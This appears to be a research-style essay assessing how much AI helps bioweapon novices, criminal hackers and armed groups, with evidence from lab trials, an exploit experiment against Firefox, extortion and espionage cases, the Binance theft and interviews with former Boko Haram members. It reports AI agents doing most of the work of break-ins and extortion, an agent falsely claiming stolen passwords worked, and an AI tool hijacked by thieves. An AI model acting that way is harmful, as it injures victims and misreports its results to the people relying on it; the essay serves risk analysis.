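Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students compete each year in a contest to engineer living systems. Many procedures also tolerate a fair amount of error.

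Active Site's trial supports part of this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, although the organisers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. AI increased the success rate further. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings strengthen the argument, because developers can fix a model's wrong answers much more easily than they can fix a novice's poor manual skills.

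The sceptics can point to the same trial. About 94% of participants did not complete the core tasks, despite having a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading about it. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the cell task, the only task with enough successes to check this.

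Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. This lack of judgement fits the finding in *LabBench* that even late-2026 agents are poor at choosing the next experiment. The degree figures that Jia and colleagues cite also cover people who had teachers, equipment and years of practice, all of which a covert attacker might lack.

The disagreement depends on how much expert judgement a dangerous project would require, which nobody can test directly. The trial partly supports both sides, because it suggests that many novices can learn individual skills quickly but few can combine them into a long project. If basic skills are easy to learn without AI, the total risk is higher, but AI can add less to it.

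Laboratory robots could make a novice's hands-on skill less important. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which an AI model wrote scripts that correctly directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA, and another system that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Such equipment would let people buy a capability that otherwise takes hands-on skill, as camera drones did for flying. Developers have begun to test how much of this work AI can do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself in a simulation with harmless organisms. A lone attacker is unlikely to own such a robot, but a wealthy group might buy one or hire a company that has one.

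### Groups, insiders and chemical weapons

The trials tested individuals, and a group needs only one of its members to succeed. Suppose an organisation trained ten people like those in Active Site's internet group, each with a 6.6% chance of completing the core tasks. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 50%

with no help from AI at all. This does not mean that such a group would have an even chance of making a weapon. The trial supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the tasks into a complete project. But it does show why a low success rate among individuals is less reassuring about an organisation with money and patience.

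Trained people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university biology to benefit more than complete beginners. They expect experts in the relevant field to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but not much basic competence, which they already have. None of the trials described here measures this difference in a laboratory. METR's author wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now, but warns that such teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define when the research is new.

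We can learn almost nothing from a trial on novices about insiders like the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks. Chan and colleagues point out that insiders can also get round checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on AI models less effective against them.

There is less evidence on chemical weapons because most earlier controlled studies focused on biology. In Amazon's exercise, experts judged the model's instruction equal to an expert teacher's in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones. The technical quality of the chemical plans still did not improve, probably because people could already find much of the same information with a search engine. The model helped somewhat with the operational side of plans that people had already written, but not enough to count as material uplift.

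A planning exercise may underestimate the danger in chemistry. Aum Shinrikyo's experience suggests that a trained chemist can turn written instructions into a product more easily than a biologist can, so good advice could matter more in practice. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems connected to robotic equipment have also planned and carried out ordinary chemical reactions. Measuring how much a novice gains would require a laboratory trial using harmless chemistry.

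### Biological design models

A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, so it may increase the number of people who can do existing work. Developers train biological design models on protein structures or genetic sequences to predict the effects of changes or propose new structures and sequences. These models don't explain to a beginner how to use the results, so they may instead increase what skilled people can achieve.

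Turning a design into something that works is still difficult. Scientists have made working proteins and the harmless Stanford viruses from AI designs, but Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which researchers made and tested a new human pathogen designed by AI. A new sequence need not be dangerous, because a pathogen capable of causing great harm would need several further properties at once, and the designer would need a laboratory to check for them. Chan and colleagues also describe a drug-discovery model that, after researchers redirected it, proposed tens of thousands of possible toxic molecules within hours, though someone would still have to make them.

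Safeguards for chatbots transfer badly to AI tools built for biology. A chatbot can refuse a request only if it recognises the danger, and a request to improve a protein can look the same whether the purpose is a medicine or a weapon. Many of these tools are also public. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues found 1,107 tools in 76 countries. Among the 57 leading tools it examined closely, 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. Filtering the training data helps only partly. Developers of one genetic model left out data on viruses that infect people, but other researchers later trained the model on such data and restored a modest ability to make relevant predictions.

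AI agents could run these tools on a user's behalf, reducing the expertise the user needs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that agents could operate protein design tools effectively but applied them inconsistently. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents can reproduce tools whose developers have withheld some details. AISI expects agents to get better at this. If they do, restricting access to a design tool will offer less protection once its developers have published a description of how it works.

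## How much does AI help criminal hackers?

AI can now do much of the technical work of hacking, and criminals have used it to extort money. It is much less clear whether AI has increased the total amount of cybercrime, because published statistics do not separate its effect from that of other changes.

### Few physical barriers

A hacker needs no laboratory or controlled materials. He or she can rehearse on a private copy of the target's software, where nobody notices a failure, and an AI agent that fails can try again for the price of more computing. Once an attack works, the hacker can use it on every victim who runs the same software.

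Exploits are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes writing them as the step traditionally most held back by a shortage of experts, and finds that frontier models have largely removed that shortage. But an attacker still has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection.

Criminals have further problems because they want money. A victim has to agree to pay, and some refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, praises the company GMO for flatly rejecting a huge ransom demand. If a victim does pay, the gang has to turn the payment into money it can spend without leading the police to its members. A model can give advice on both problems, but it cannot make a victim pay or stop an accomplice from talking.

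Besides ready-made hacking tools, criminals can buy access to networks and payment services. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of this underground economy, but that a private AI agent could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

A short calculation shows why the number of tasks matters. If AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

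1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose a gang spends 100 hours on each victim, 30 of them on breaking in. If AI makes breaking in ten times as fast, the total falls to 73 hours, so the gang can attack only about 1.4 times as many victims in the same time. If AI instead speeds up 80 of the 100 hours that much, the total falls to 28 hours and the gang can attack about 3.6 times as many. Neither figure accounts for victims who refuse to pay or the added risk of arrest from attacking more victims.

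### Epoch AI's browser experiment

Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix in their code before users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. This used to take rare expertise or special access to a frontier model.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could do this alone. They used GLM-5.3, which Z.ai deliberately trained to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). They targeted the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users.

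For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model the browser, some simple tools and only the information that was public on the version's release day. Mozilla describes security fixes in Firefox's code as ordinary improvements, so the model had to identify which changes mattered. After an opening instruction, it worked without human help for up to 48 hours in an offline test environment. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) lists the six versions, which were all the releases current between September 17 and October 26.

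GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six. In each case it built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work.

The low price applies to someone who already has a working setup and wants to repeat the attack on the next release. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research as a whole, including the cost of preliminary tests and of building a realistic environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six attacks. A criminal might not need all of that preparation, but would be unlikely to succeed with the first $1,000.

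Six successes in six tests would put the true success rate above about 54% if the tests were independent. They were not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27, so similar attacks should now be harder.

Ament and colleagues spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and none succeeded. So the method does not automatically work on every browser, though they think better instructions or a stronger model might change the result.

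The experiment does not measure uplift because it had no comparison group of hackers working without AI. It does show that the model had the ability, and that using it took little labour once experts had prepared the environment. The researchers also did not have to lure anyone to the page, evade a company's monitoring or turn a stolen file into money.

Anthropic's earlier results help to explain why attacking a whole release may be easier than attacking one fix. Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, or 44%. Those exploits had a different goal from Epoch AI's, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. But an attacker can choose among all the fixes waiting for release. If five were available, each with an independent 44% chance, the chance that at least one would yield an exploit is

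1 − (10/18)⁵ ≈ 95%

### How fast would updates have to be?

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, and the model needed less than two days. Suppose developers publish fixes at random times between releases, every fix goes into the next release, and users install it at once. If releases are c days apart and an attacker needs b days to build an exploit, with b less than c, the average time during which the attacker can use it is

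(c − b)² / 2c

If the attacker needs two days (b = 2), releases four weeks apart leave about 12 days of exposure per fix, and weekly releases leave 1.8 days. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, weekly releases leave 3 days of exposure per fix, while daily releases would leave 3 hours.

These figures make defenders look safer than they are. On the day each Firefox version came out, Mozilla's public code already contained fixes that the version lacked, so even users who updated immediately were exposed. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public one. Mythos Preview also built complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public.

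Delivering updates faster also fails if they miss part of the problem. Alpine Linux, an open-source operating system project, updated the GitLab server where it stores and manages code, but then found that a flaw in an underlying component remained open, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026). The project rebuilt the server after someone tried to exploit the flaw.

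### Criminals caught using AI

Anthropic reported the best-documented criminal case in August 2025. Someone used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, chose which data to take and studied the victims' finances to suggest how much to demand.

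Human gangs had carried out the same kind of extortion for years, but AI seems to have let one person do the work of several, much as Saxe predicts. That is real uplift, although the report did not establish how far that person would have got without Claude or how many victims paid.

The report also described a seller in Britain who asked $400 to $1,200 for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built the more difficult parts of the ransomware without Claude. This is stronger evidence that AI supplied a missing skill, but the buyers could already have bought ransomware from other sellers.

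In an earlier and cruder case, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man in May 2024. He had no background in computing but had used publicly available AI services to write ransomware. There were no reports that the ransomware had harmed anyone.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work in an attempt to spy on about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A state agency has trained staff and no fear of arrest at home, so its success with an AI agent is weak evidence of what an extortion gang could do with the same one.

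All of Anthropic's cases involve people who used a closed model and got caught. A criminal who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with its developer, so if criminals switch to these models, reports like Anthropic's will leave out a growing part of the problem. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and that defenders can benefit from it too.

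### The disclosures of October 2026

In October 2026, security teams disclosed so many serious software flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight sets of problems from about one week. The most prominent was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use.

*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that several teams had used OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Sol to find the flaws. A security company that knew only that a problem in PHP was coming found the same one that night by giving a frontier model a very simple instruction. The bug had been in PHP for 14 years. Someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody thought it was important at the time.

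The developers planned to release the fix before publishing the details, but one company shipped it more than six hours early. Some websites shut down or stopped accepting posts while they waited. The Internet Archive went offline briefly and used Claude to repair its older versions of PHP.

Attackers moved quickly too. Amazon traced exploitation attempts back to October 17, four days before the planned disclosure. On October 22, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million with the fix. But *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) found that none of the dozens of experts consulted had seen a successful attack by October 23. A standard protection built into operating systems stopped many of the circulating exploits from working outside laboratory conditions.

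The failed attempts looked largely criminal. Several companies linked them to botnets, networks of hijacked devices used to attack other computers. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, distinguished these mass attempts from targeted attacks that were probably the work of states. He had personally seen evidence only of the mass attempts.

Successful attacks followed within a week. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported on October 29 that the monitoring company GreyNoise had recorded at least six. The security company Dream described a suspected Chinese operation that combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to breach servers affiliated with the US government. *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attackers breached 25 servers and built their exploit with help from AI.

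The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that someone also stole login secrets from a European government body, apparently using AI agents. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that by October 30 attackers had taken over some firewalls but no sites running WordPress, the popular publishing software.

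The events of October were therefore strong evidence that AI can find serious flaws in software that people have used for years, but much weaker evidence that criminals gained from it. There were few confirmed successes, and the best-described one appeared to be the work of a state. Attackers also need new flaws less than the headlines suggested. That same month, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026) warned that hackers were stealing data using flaws catalogued between 2014 and 2023. If government-linked hackers can still succeed with flaws that old, many criminals can too.

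### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The theft may look like the catastrophic AI-assisted crime that people had feared, but North Korean state hackers steal to fund their government. Unlike an ordinary gang, they have salaries, years to prepare and a country that will not extradite them.

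According to Futurism's November account of Binance's investigation, the attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The case shows that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to their systems, but it is not evidence that AI gave the thieves skills they lacked.

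| Case | Attacker | AI's reported part | Possible without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | Criminal | Break-ins, choice of data, size of demands | Yes, probably with a larger team |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Criminal | Wrote parts the seller could not | Yes, for a skilled programmer |
| Espionage, 2025 | Chinese state, according to Anthropic | 80–90% of the work | Yes, with more staff |
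| Mass PHP2Shell attempts, 2026 | Largely botnet operators | Not established | Yes, though the early attempts failed |
| Breach of 25 servers, 2026 | Suspected Chinese group | Helped to build the exploit | Probably, given time and skill |
| Binance theft, 2026 | North Korea, according to the FBI | Attackers hijacked the victim's AI tool | Most steps |

### Lambert's reconsideration

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has long defended open-weight models. In his April 2026 post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that a freely available model as capable as Mythos raised a more tangible risk than earlier open models had. By early autumn he was less worried. GLM-5.3 had reached that level and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's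 weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no sudden jump in risk.

The October disclosures came a few weeks later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by the earlier view but admits being nervous about it. Lambert concedes that "fine" was too vague, that the software industry now faces an expensive and turbulent change in how it works, and that some AI safety writers had described that prospect reasonably. Lambert still rejects the stronger warnings, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's claim that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

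Lambert mainly argues that several things must go right for an attacker before a flaw causes harm. In Epoch AI's experiment, for example, someone would still have had to get Firefox users to visit the page. Lambert also distinguishes technology companies having to work much harder from public infrastructure failing, and so far only the first has happened.

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) offers a reason to expect this to continue. It argues that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation they chose, so AI adds little to their abilities, while defenders have more people, more computing power and a strong motive to catch up. Saxe adds that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for years without transforming crime. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* accepts that criminals with open models could do billions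 of dollars of damage, but argues that society would see the damage and could respond, and so need not prevent it in advance.

These arguments are reasonable for theft and extortion but weaker for attacks on hospitals or power supplies, where the first serious incident could kill people. A government also cannot recall the model after the damage is done, so it would have to respond with better defences and more arrests.

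Lambert's evidence is too thin to support the conclusion. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for only two months when Lambert wrote the reconsideration. The Binance thieves spent months preparing, so a gang that started using the new model in September might not have attacked anyone yet. But October's events are not good evidence against Lambert either, because the teams that found the PHP flaws used a closed model. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and it is unclear what criminals will do as these models continue to improve. Mantell and Stewart expect an increase in attacks that exploit the patch gap.

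### Do crime figures show a rise?

No public data yet show that AI has made criminals as a whole more effective. Ransomware payments are the most obvious place to look, because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency that analysts can trace. The tracing company Chainalysis estimated that payments fell 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. Models at that time were much less capable than GLM-5.3, so the fall isn't evidence about how much GLM-5.3 helps criminals. But because payments can change this much in a year for other reasons, a rise of 10% or 20% due to AI would be hard to detect.

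Payments can also stay level while attacks increase, since

total payments = successful attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

If AI helped gangs attack 50% more victims, but the share who paid fell from 36% to 24%, the total paid would not change. Broader figures for cryptocurrency theft can rise for reasons that have little to do with ordinary criminals. The Binance theft alone was nearly eight times as large as all the ransomware payments in Chainalysis's estimate for 2024, so including it would show a huge rise.

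The time attackers take to exploit a flaw is a more direct measure of technical skill. Mandiant, Google's security company, found that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 32 in 2021–2022 and 5 in 2023. Nearly all of that decline came before AI models could write a serious exploit. In September 2026 attackers exploited a GitLab flaw one day after its disclosure (Arghire 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*), but the average was already so short that one fast attack is no evidence of a change.

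Lambert points to an exponential rise in known software flaws. AI probably accounts for much of that rise, but the figure measures discoveries, not break-ins. Mowshowitz observed on October 29 that researchers testing defences had been responsible for most of the important hacks so far, and expected that luck to run out.

Nobody has a reliable count of attackers. Gangs change their names, share members and exaggerate their lists of victims, while many victims never tell the police. Investigators could gather better evidence by recording, for every arrest or break-in, what the attackers could do before they used AI. If they found a growing number of novices carrying out attacks that once took an expert, that would be hard to explain without AI.

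## What are armed groups and extremists doing with AI?

Armed groups and extremists use AI mainly to make and translate propaganda. Some also use it to plan attacks and troubleshoot weapons. The most detailed evidence comes from Nigeria, where Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher on terrorism and technology, interviewed former members of the insurgent group Boko Haram.

### Inside Boko Haram

Juelich held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, including commanders and fighters, from both of Boko Haram's rival factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that getting people to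 talk still took a lot of trust-building.

The former members described using six widely available chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, before, during and after operations. They asked for help identifying captured equipment, fixing weapons, designing explosives and planning attacks, and afterwards asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter told Juelich that the chatbots appealed because "trial and error can kill you," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

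Both factions set up special units to run the chatbots. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or to the unit, which consulted the AI and sent back an answer. Contacts linked to Islamic State helped the units manage paid subscriptions. Foreign jihadists also came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session had 30 to 50 people. The first sessions therefore took place within about a year of ChatGPT's release.

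Outside observers had missed most of this. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as having "little sophistication" and mentioned video and text editing by the Islamic State faction. Analysts abroad can study the propaganda that groups publish, but they rarely see what a commander asks an AI about a broken weapon.

### Did AI make Boko Haram deadlier?

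In Juelich's study, one former member said that the group's bombs became more powerful after it consulted AI. Another said that the group had once sent 200 fighters into battle and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that AI made any otherwise impossible attack possible.

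It is hard to measure the advice's effect from such memories. Losing 60 of 200 fighters is a loss rate of 30%. At the same rate, a force of 20 would lose 6, so the group would have lost far fewer men even if the advice had not improved its tactics. Whether the group became deadlier depends on how much harm the smaller force did.

Other things also changed besides AI. The foreign trainers came through networks that had long passed on skills with weapons and drones, and the trainers may have taught some of those skills too. Groups also improve with practice. Broekaert and Clarke describe in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* how Islamic State made its vehicle bombs steadily more lethal in the mid-2010s by trial and error, without chatbots. Users' impressions are also a poor guide to how much AI helps, since even experienced programmers have misjudged whether it was speeding them up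 or slowing them down.

A better test would compare units whose commanders had AI training with units whose commanders did not:

estimated effect = (change in harm per attack, trained units) − (change in harm per attack, untrained units)

This would account for changes that affected the whole group, such as a new supply of weapons. The result would still be misleading if the leaders had chosen their best commanders for training, which seems likely.

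The interviews are much stronger evidence of how the group organised its use of AI. Interviewees knew at first hand who had a laptop and who had to ask permission, and members of rival factions described similar arrangements. These arrangements could matter more than any single answer from a chatbot. Broekaert and Clarke note that Islamic State's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. A group with trained operators and several accounts might recover some of the expertise it loses more quickly.

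### Propaganda and translation

Islamic State supporters began experimenting with AI-generated images around 2023. After the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024, one supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader. Others argued about whether their religion allowed this. In later videos, supporters blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a prohibition on depicting living beings.

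In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty. It soon withdrew that claim but kept the accompanying advice, which Broekaert and Clarke found shallow and often banal. One suggestion was to ask a chatbot for business ideas, such as modest fashion. At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has also offered workshops on making visual propaganda with AI, according to CSIS.

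AI has clearly made this work cheaper. A small media team can now publish in languages that none of its members speak. But Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that the extra output had brought Islamic State a larger audience, more recruits or more violence. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, suggests why. If a group and its competitors all publish ten times as much, the group's share of what people see stays the same. Followers who prize religious authority may also distrust a sermon that a machine wrote. And in some places, few people are online to see this material. In Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, only 13% of the population used the internet in 2025.

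### Plots and lone attackers

Lone attackers have also consulted chatbots. The table lists cases from Broekaert and Clarke, CSIS, the West Point article and Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*.

| Case | Reported role of AI | Basis | Did AI add to the attacker's ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | A man with a crossbow had discussed killing Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot "girlfriend" | Criminal conviction | No sign of it; the chatbot's role was emotional |
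| Las Vegas vehicle bombing, January 2025 | Help with an explosive device | Police | Possibly |
| Vienna, April 2025 | An 18-year-old Islamic State sympathiser shared violent fantasies and asked about explosives | Chat records | Unknown; investigators found no imminent plot |
| Delhi bombing, November 2025 | The main suspect, linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, allegedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about building a weapon | Charge sheet | Unclear, because he also had YouTube |
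| School shooting in Canada, February 2026 | The attacker allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand | Press reports | Unknown |

None of these cases shows what the person could have done with a search engine alone, so none of them measures uplift.

Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) cites research by Broekaert and Lucas Webber that found documented plots involving commercial AI increased significantly in 2025. Some increase was inevitable. As chatbots became ordinary tools, more plotters would have used them even if they were no help, and investigators had more reason to look for chat records.

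But the documented cases are also incomplete. Many foiled plots never become public, and a plotter who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no record on a company's servers. On Islamic State's main chat server, Broekaert and Clarke found one user recommending local models because no company could report users' questions to the authorities.

### Gradual change or upheaval?

In their July 2026 CSIS analysis, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", because terrorists prefer methods they know will work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade, and AI would mostly make the people who use them somewhat more competent.

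Cumulative effects can still be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that terrorists kill 5,000 people a year by ordinary means and AI makes their attacks 10% more lethal. That would mean 500 more deaths a year, a hundred times as many as the 2001 anthrax letters caused. The increase might be almost invisible in the statistics, because the number of deaths varies by more than 10% from year to year.

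Broekaert and Clarke argue that predictions of upheaval go beyond what armed groups and extremists have done with AI so far. They conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately increases the danger of more likely ones, and they ask forecasters to separate what is possible from what a particular group would plausibly do. They find little reassurance in this, because groups tend to adopt a technology in stages. Groups start with clumsy experiments and refine them until something works, and then use rises sharply. The early experiments look much the same whether or not a breakthrough follows. Broekaert and Clarke quote a fellow analyst who dismissed early warnings about drones. He had pictured terrorists trying to copy the American military's large drones, but Islamic State adapted small ones.

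Their evidence is also better on propaganda than on planning, because they searched the open channels of Islamic State's chat server but not the private ones. Juelich's interviews revealed much more practical use than those channels did. The predictions therefore went beyond a record of use that was incomplete, but the additional use Juelich found was by a group getting better at familiar kinds of attack, which fits the CSIS forecast well.

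Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies have concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, while the likeliest danger is help with guns and explosives. Brobst imagines militants who capture a heavy machine gun and use AI to translate its Russian manual. Juelich's interviewees described a similar use, identifying seized military hardware.

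### Do plots fail through incompetence?

Brobst's argument depends partly on the claim that technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks, and that better information can overcome them. Brobst gives no figures, but Europol, the EU's police agency, publishes separate figures for attacks that were attempted but failed and attacks that the authorities stopped beforehand, which allow a rough check.

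| Year | Completed | Failed | Foiled by the authorities | Rise in completed attacks if none had failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 9 | 13 | 9% |
| 2024 | 34 | 5 | 19 | 15% |

Over the two years, the authorities stopped 32 attacks, more than twice as many as failed on their own. If AI had made every one of those failed attacks succeed, the number of completed attacks would have risen only modestly. The figures cover one region and count attacks on property, so they are a poor guide to Nigeria. They also leave out some incompetence, since careless plotters are easier to catch and people who give up early aren't counted. Still, they are not evidence that incompetence is the main reason Europe doesn't have many more attacks.

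Incompetence could matter more for how many people an attack kills. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing (5 dead) with the Oklahoma City bombing (168), and the San Bernardino shooting (14) with the 2015 Paris attacks (130), and attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics. The comparison of the bombings is fair up to a point, though the Oklahoma City bombers had military training and obtained a very large quantity of material. The Paris comparison is weaker because two people carried out the San Bernardino attack, whereas Islamic State sent a whole team to Paris, some of them with combat experience in Syria. A chatbot could have improved the San Bernardino couple's plan but not supplied more attackers.

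If more plots fail because police stop them than because the attackers are incompetent, AI may help attackers most by keeping them hidden. Islamic State has used "virtual planners", members who coach supporters abroad over the internet, and intelligence services can intercept their messages. Broekaert and Clarke expect chatbots to take over some of this coaching, and a model running privately would leave no messages to intercept. A closed model can instead expose its user, as in Vienna, where the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT became evidence.

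### Drones that choose their own targets

Terrorists may also use AI that armies would reject as too inaccurate. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, considers drones that pick targets without a pilot, using freely available models that classify what a camera sees. He argues that inaccuracy, wasted equipment and the outcry over hitting the wrong people will restrain states more than terrorists. Fishman once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now sells safety services to AI companies.

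The argument can be put as a simple threshold. Let p be the chance that the drone picks an intended target, G the value that the user places on hitting one, and L the cost to the user of hitting something else. Leaving aside the price of the drone, an attack is worthwhile to the user if

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (G + L)

An army that considers a wrong hit nine times as bad as a right hit is good (L = 9) needs its drone to be correct more than 90% of the time. A group that considers a wrong hit only a quarter as bad as a right hit is good (L = 0.25) needs more than 20%. For a group that wants to frighten a whole city, L may be close to zero, and then almost any accuracy is enough. An insurgent group that lives among the people it might hit has a higher L, so its threshold is closer to the army's.

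Weak models might be good enough, but a group would still need a reason to use them. A person watching through the drone's camera chooses targets better than a crude vision model can. Autonomy is useful mainly when jamming cuts the link to the pilot, or when one person wants to launch more drones than they can fly. Broekaert and Clarke think terrorists may well decide that simple piloted drones are more efficient.

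So far, there is more evidence of armed groups using simple drones than AI-enabled ones. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, but that count is not limited to non-state actors and includes drones that used no AI. Two researchers have suggested that al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel may already be using open AI models to modify its drones. Broekaert and Clarke consider this unproven, and they found no clear evidence that Islamic State had used autonomous drones or weapons. In an article written mostly in late 2024, Fishman expected attacks with at least partly autonomous weapons within a few years.

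### Which part of the gap has narrowed?

The clearest change is that AI can now do some of the skilled work for which groups used to have to recruit people. The best-documented examples are translation and video editing, which affect the harm a group can do only indirectly. Technical and tactical advice matters more, and Juelich's evidence suggests that at least one insurgent organisation, Boko Haram, now gets it routinely. Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and places to train, but it was short of specialists, and a chatbot can do part of their work.

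Nothing comparable has happened with materials or organisation. Boko Haram needed foreign trainers and a chain of command to make good use of AI, and a lone attacker has neither. Some of its former members told Juelich that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, but they described only conventional uses of AI.

Nobody has yet shown that the advice increased the number of people killed. The chatbot companies may be able to find out, because Boko Haram's units paid for subscriptions. If a company can identify the accounts and still has the records, investigators could compare the dates and subjects of the questions with the attacks that followed. They won't be able to do this with a group that runs open-weight models on its own machines.

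## Can defenders make use of the delay?

A delay of a few months is enough to protect web browsers and many business servers. It is too short for most industrial equipment, and in biology the most useful defences take years to build.

### Giving defenders the model first

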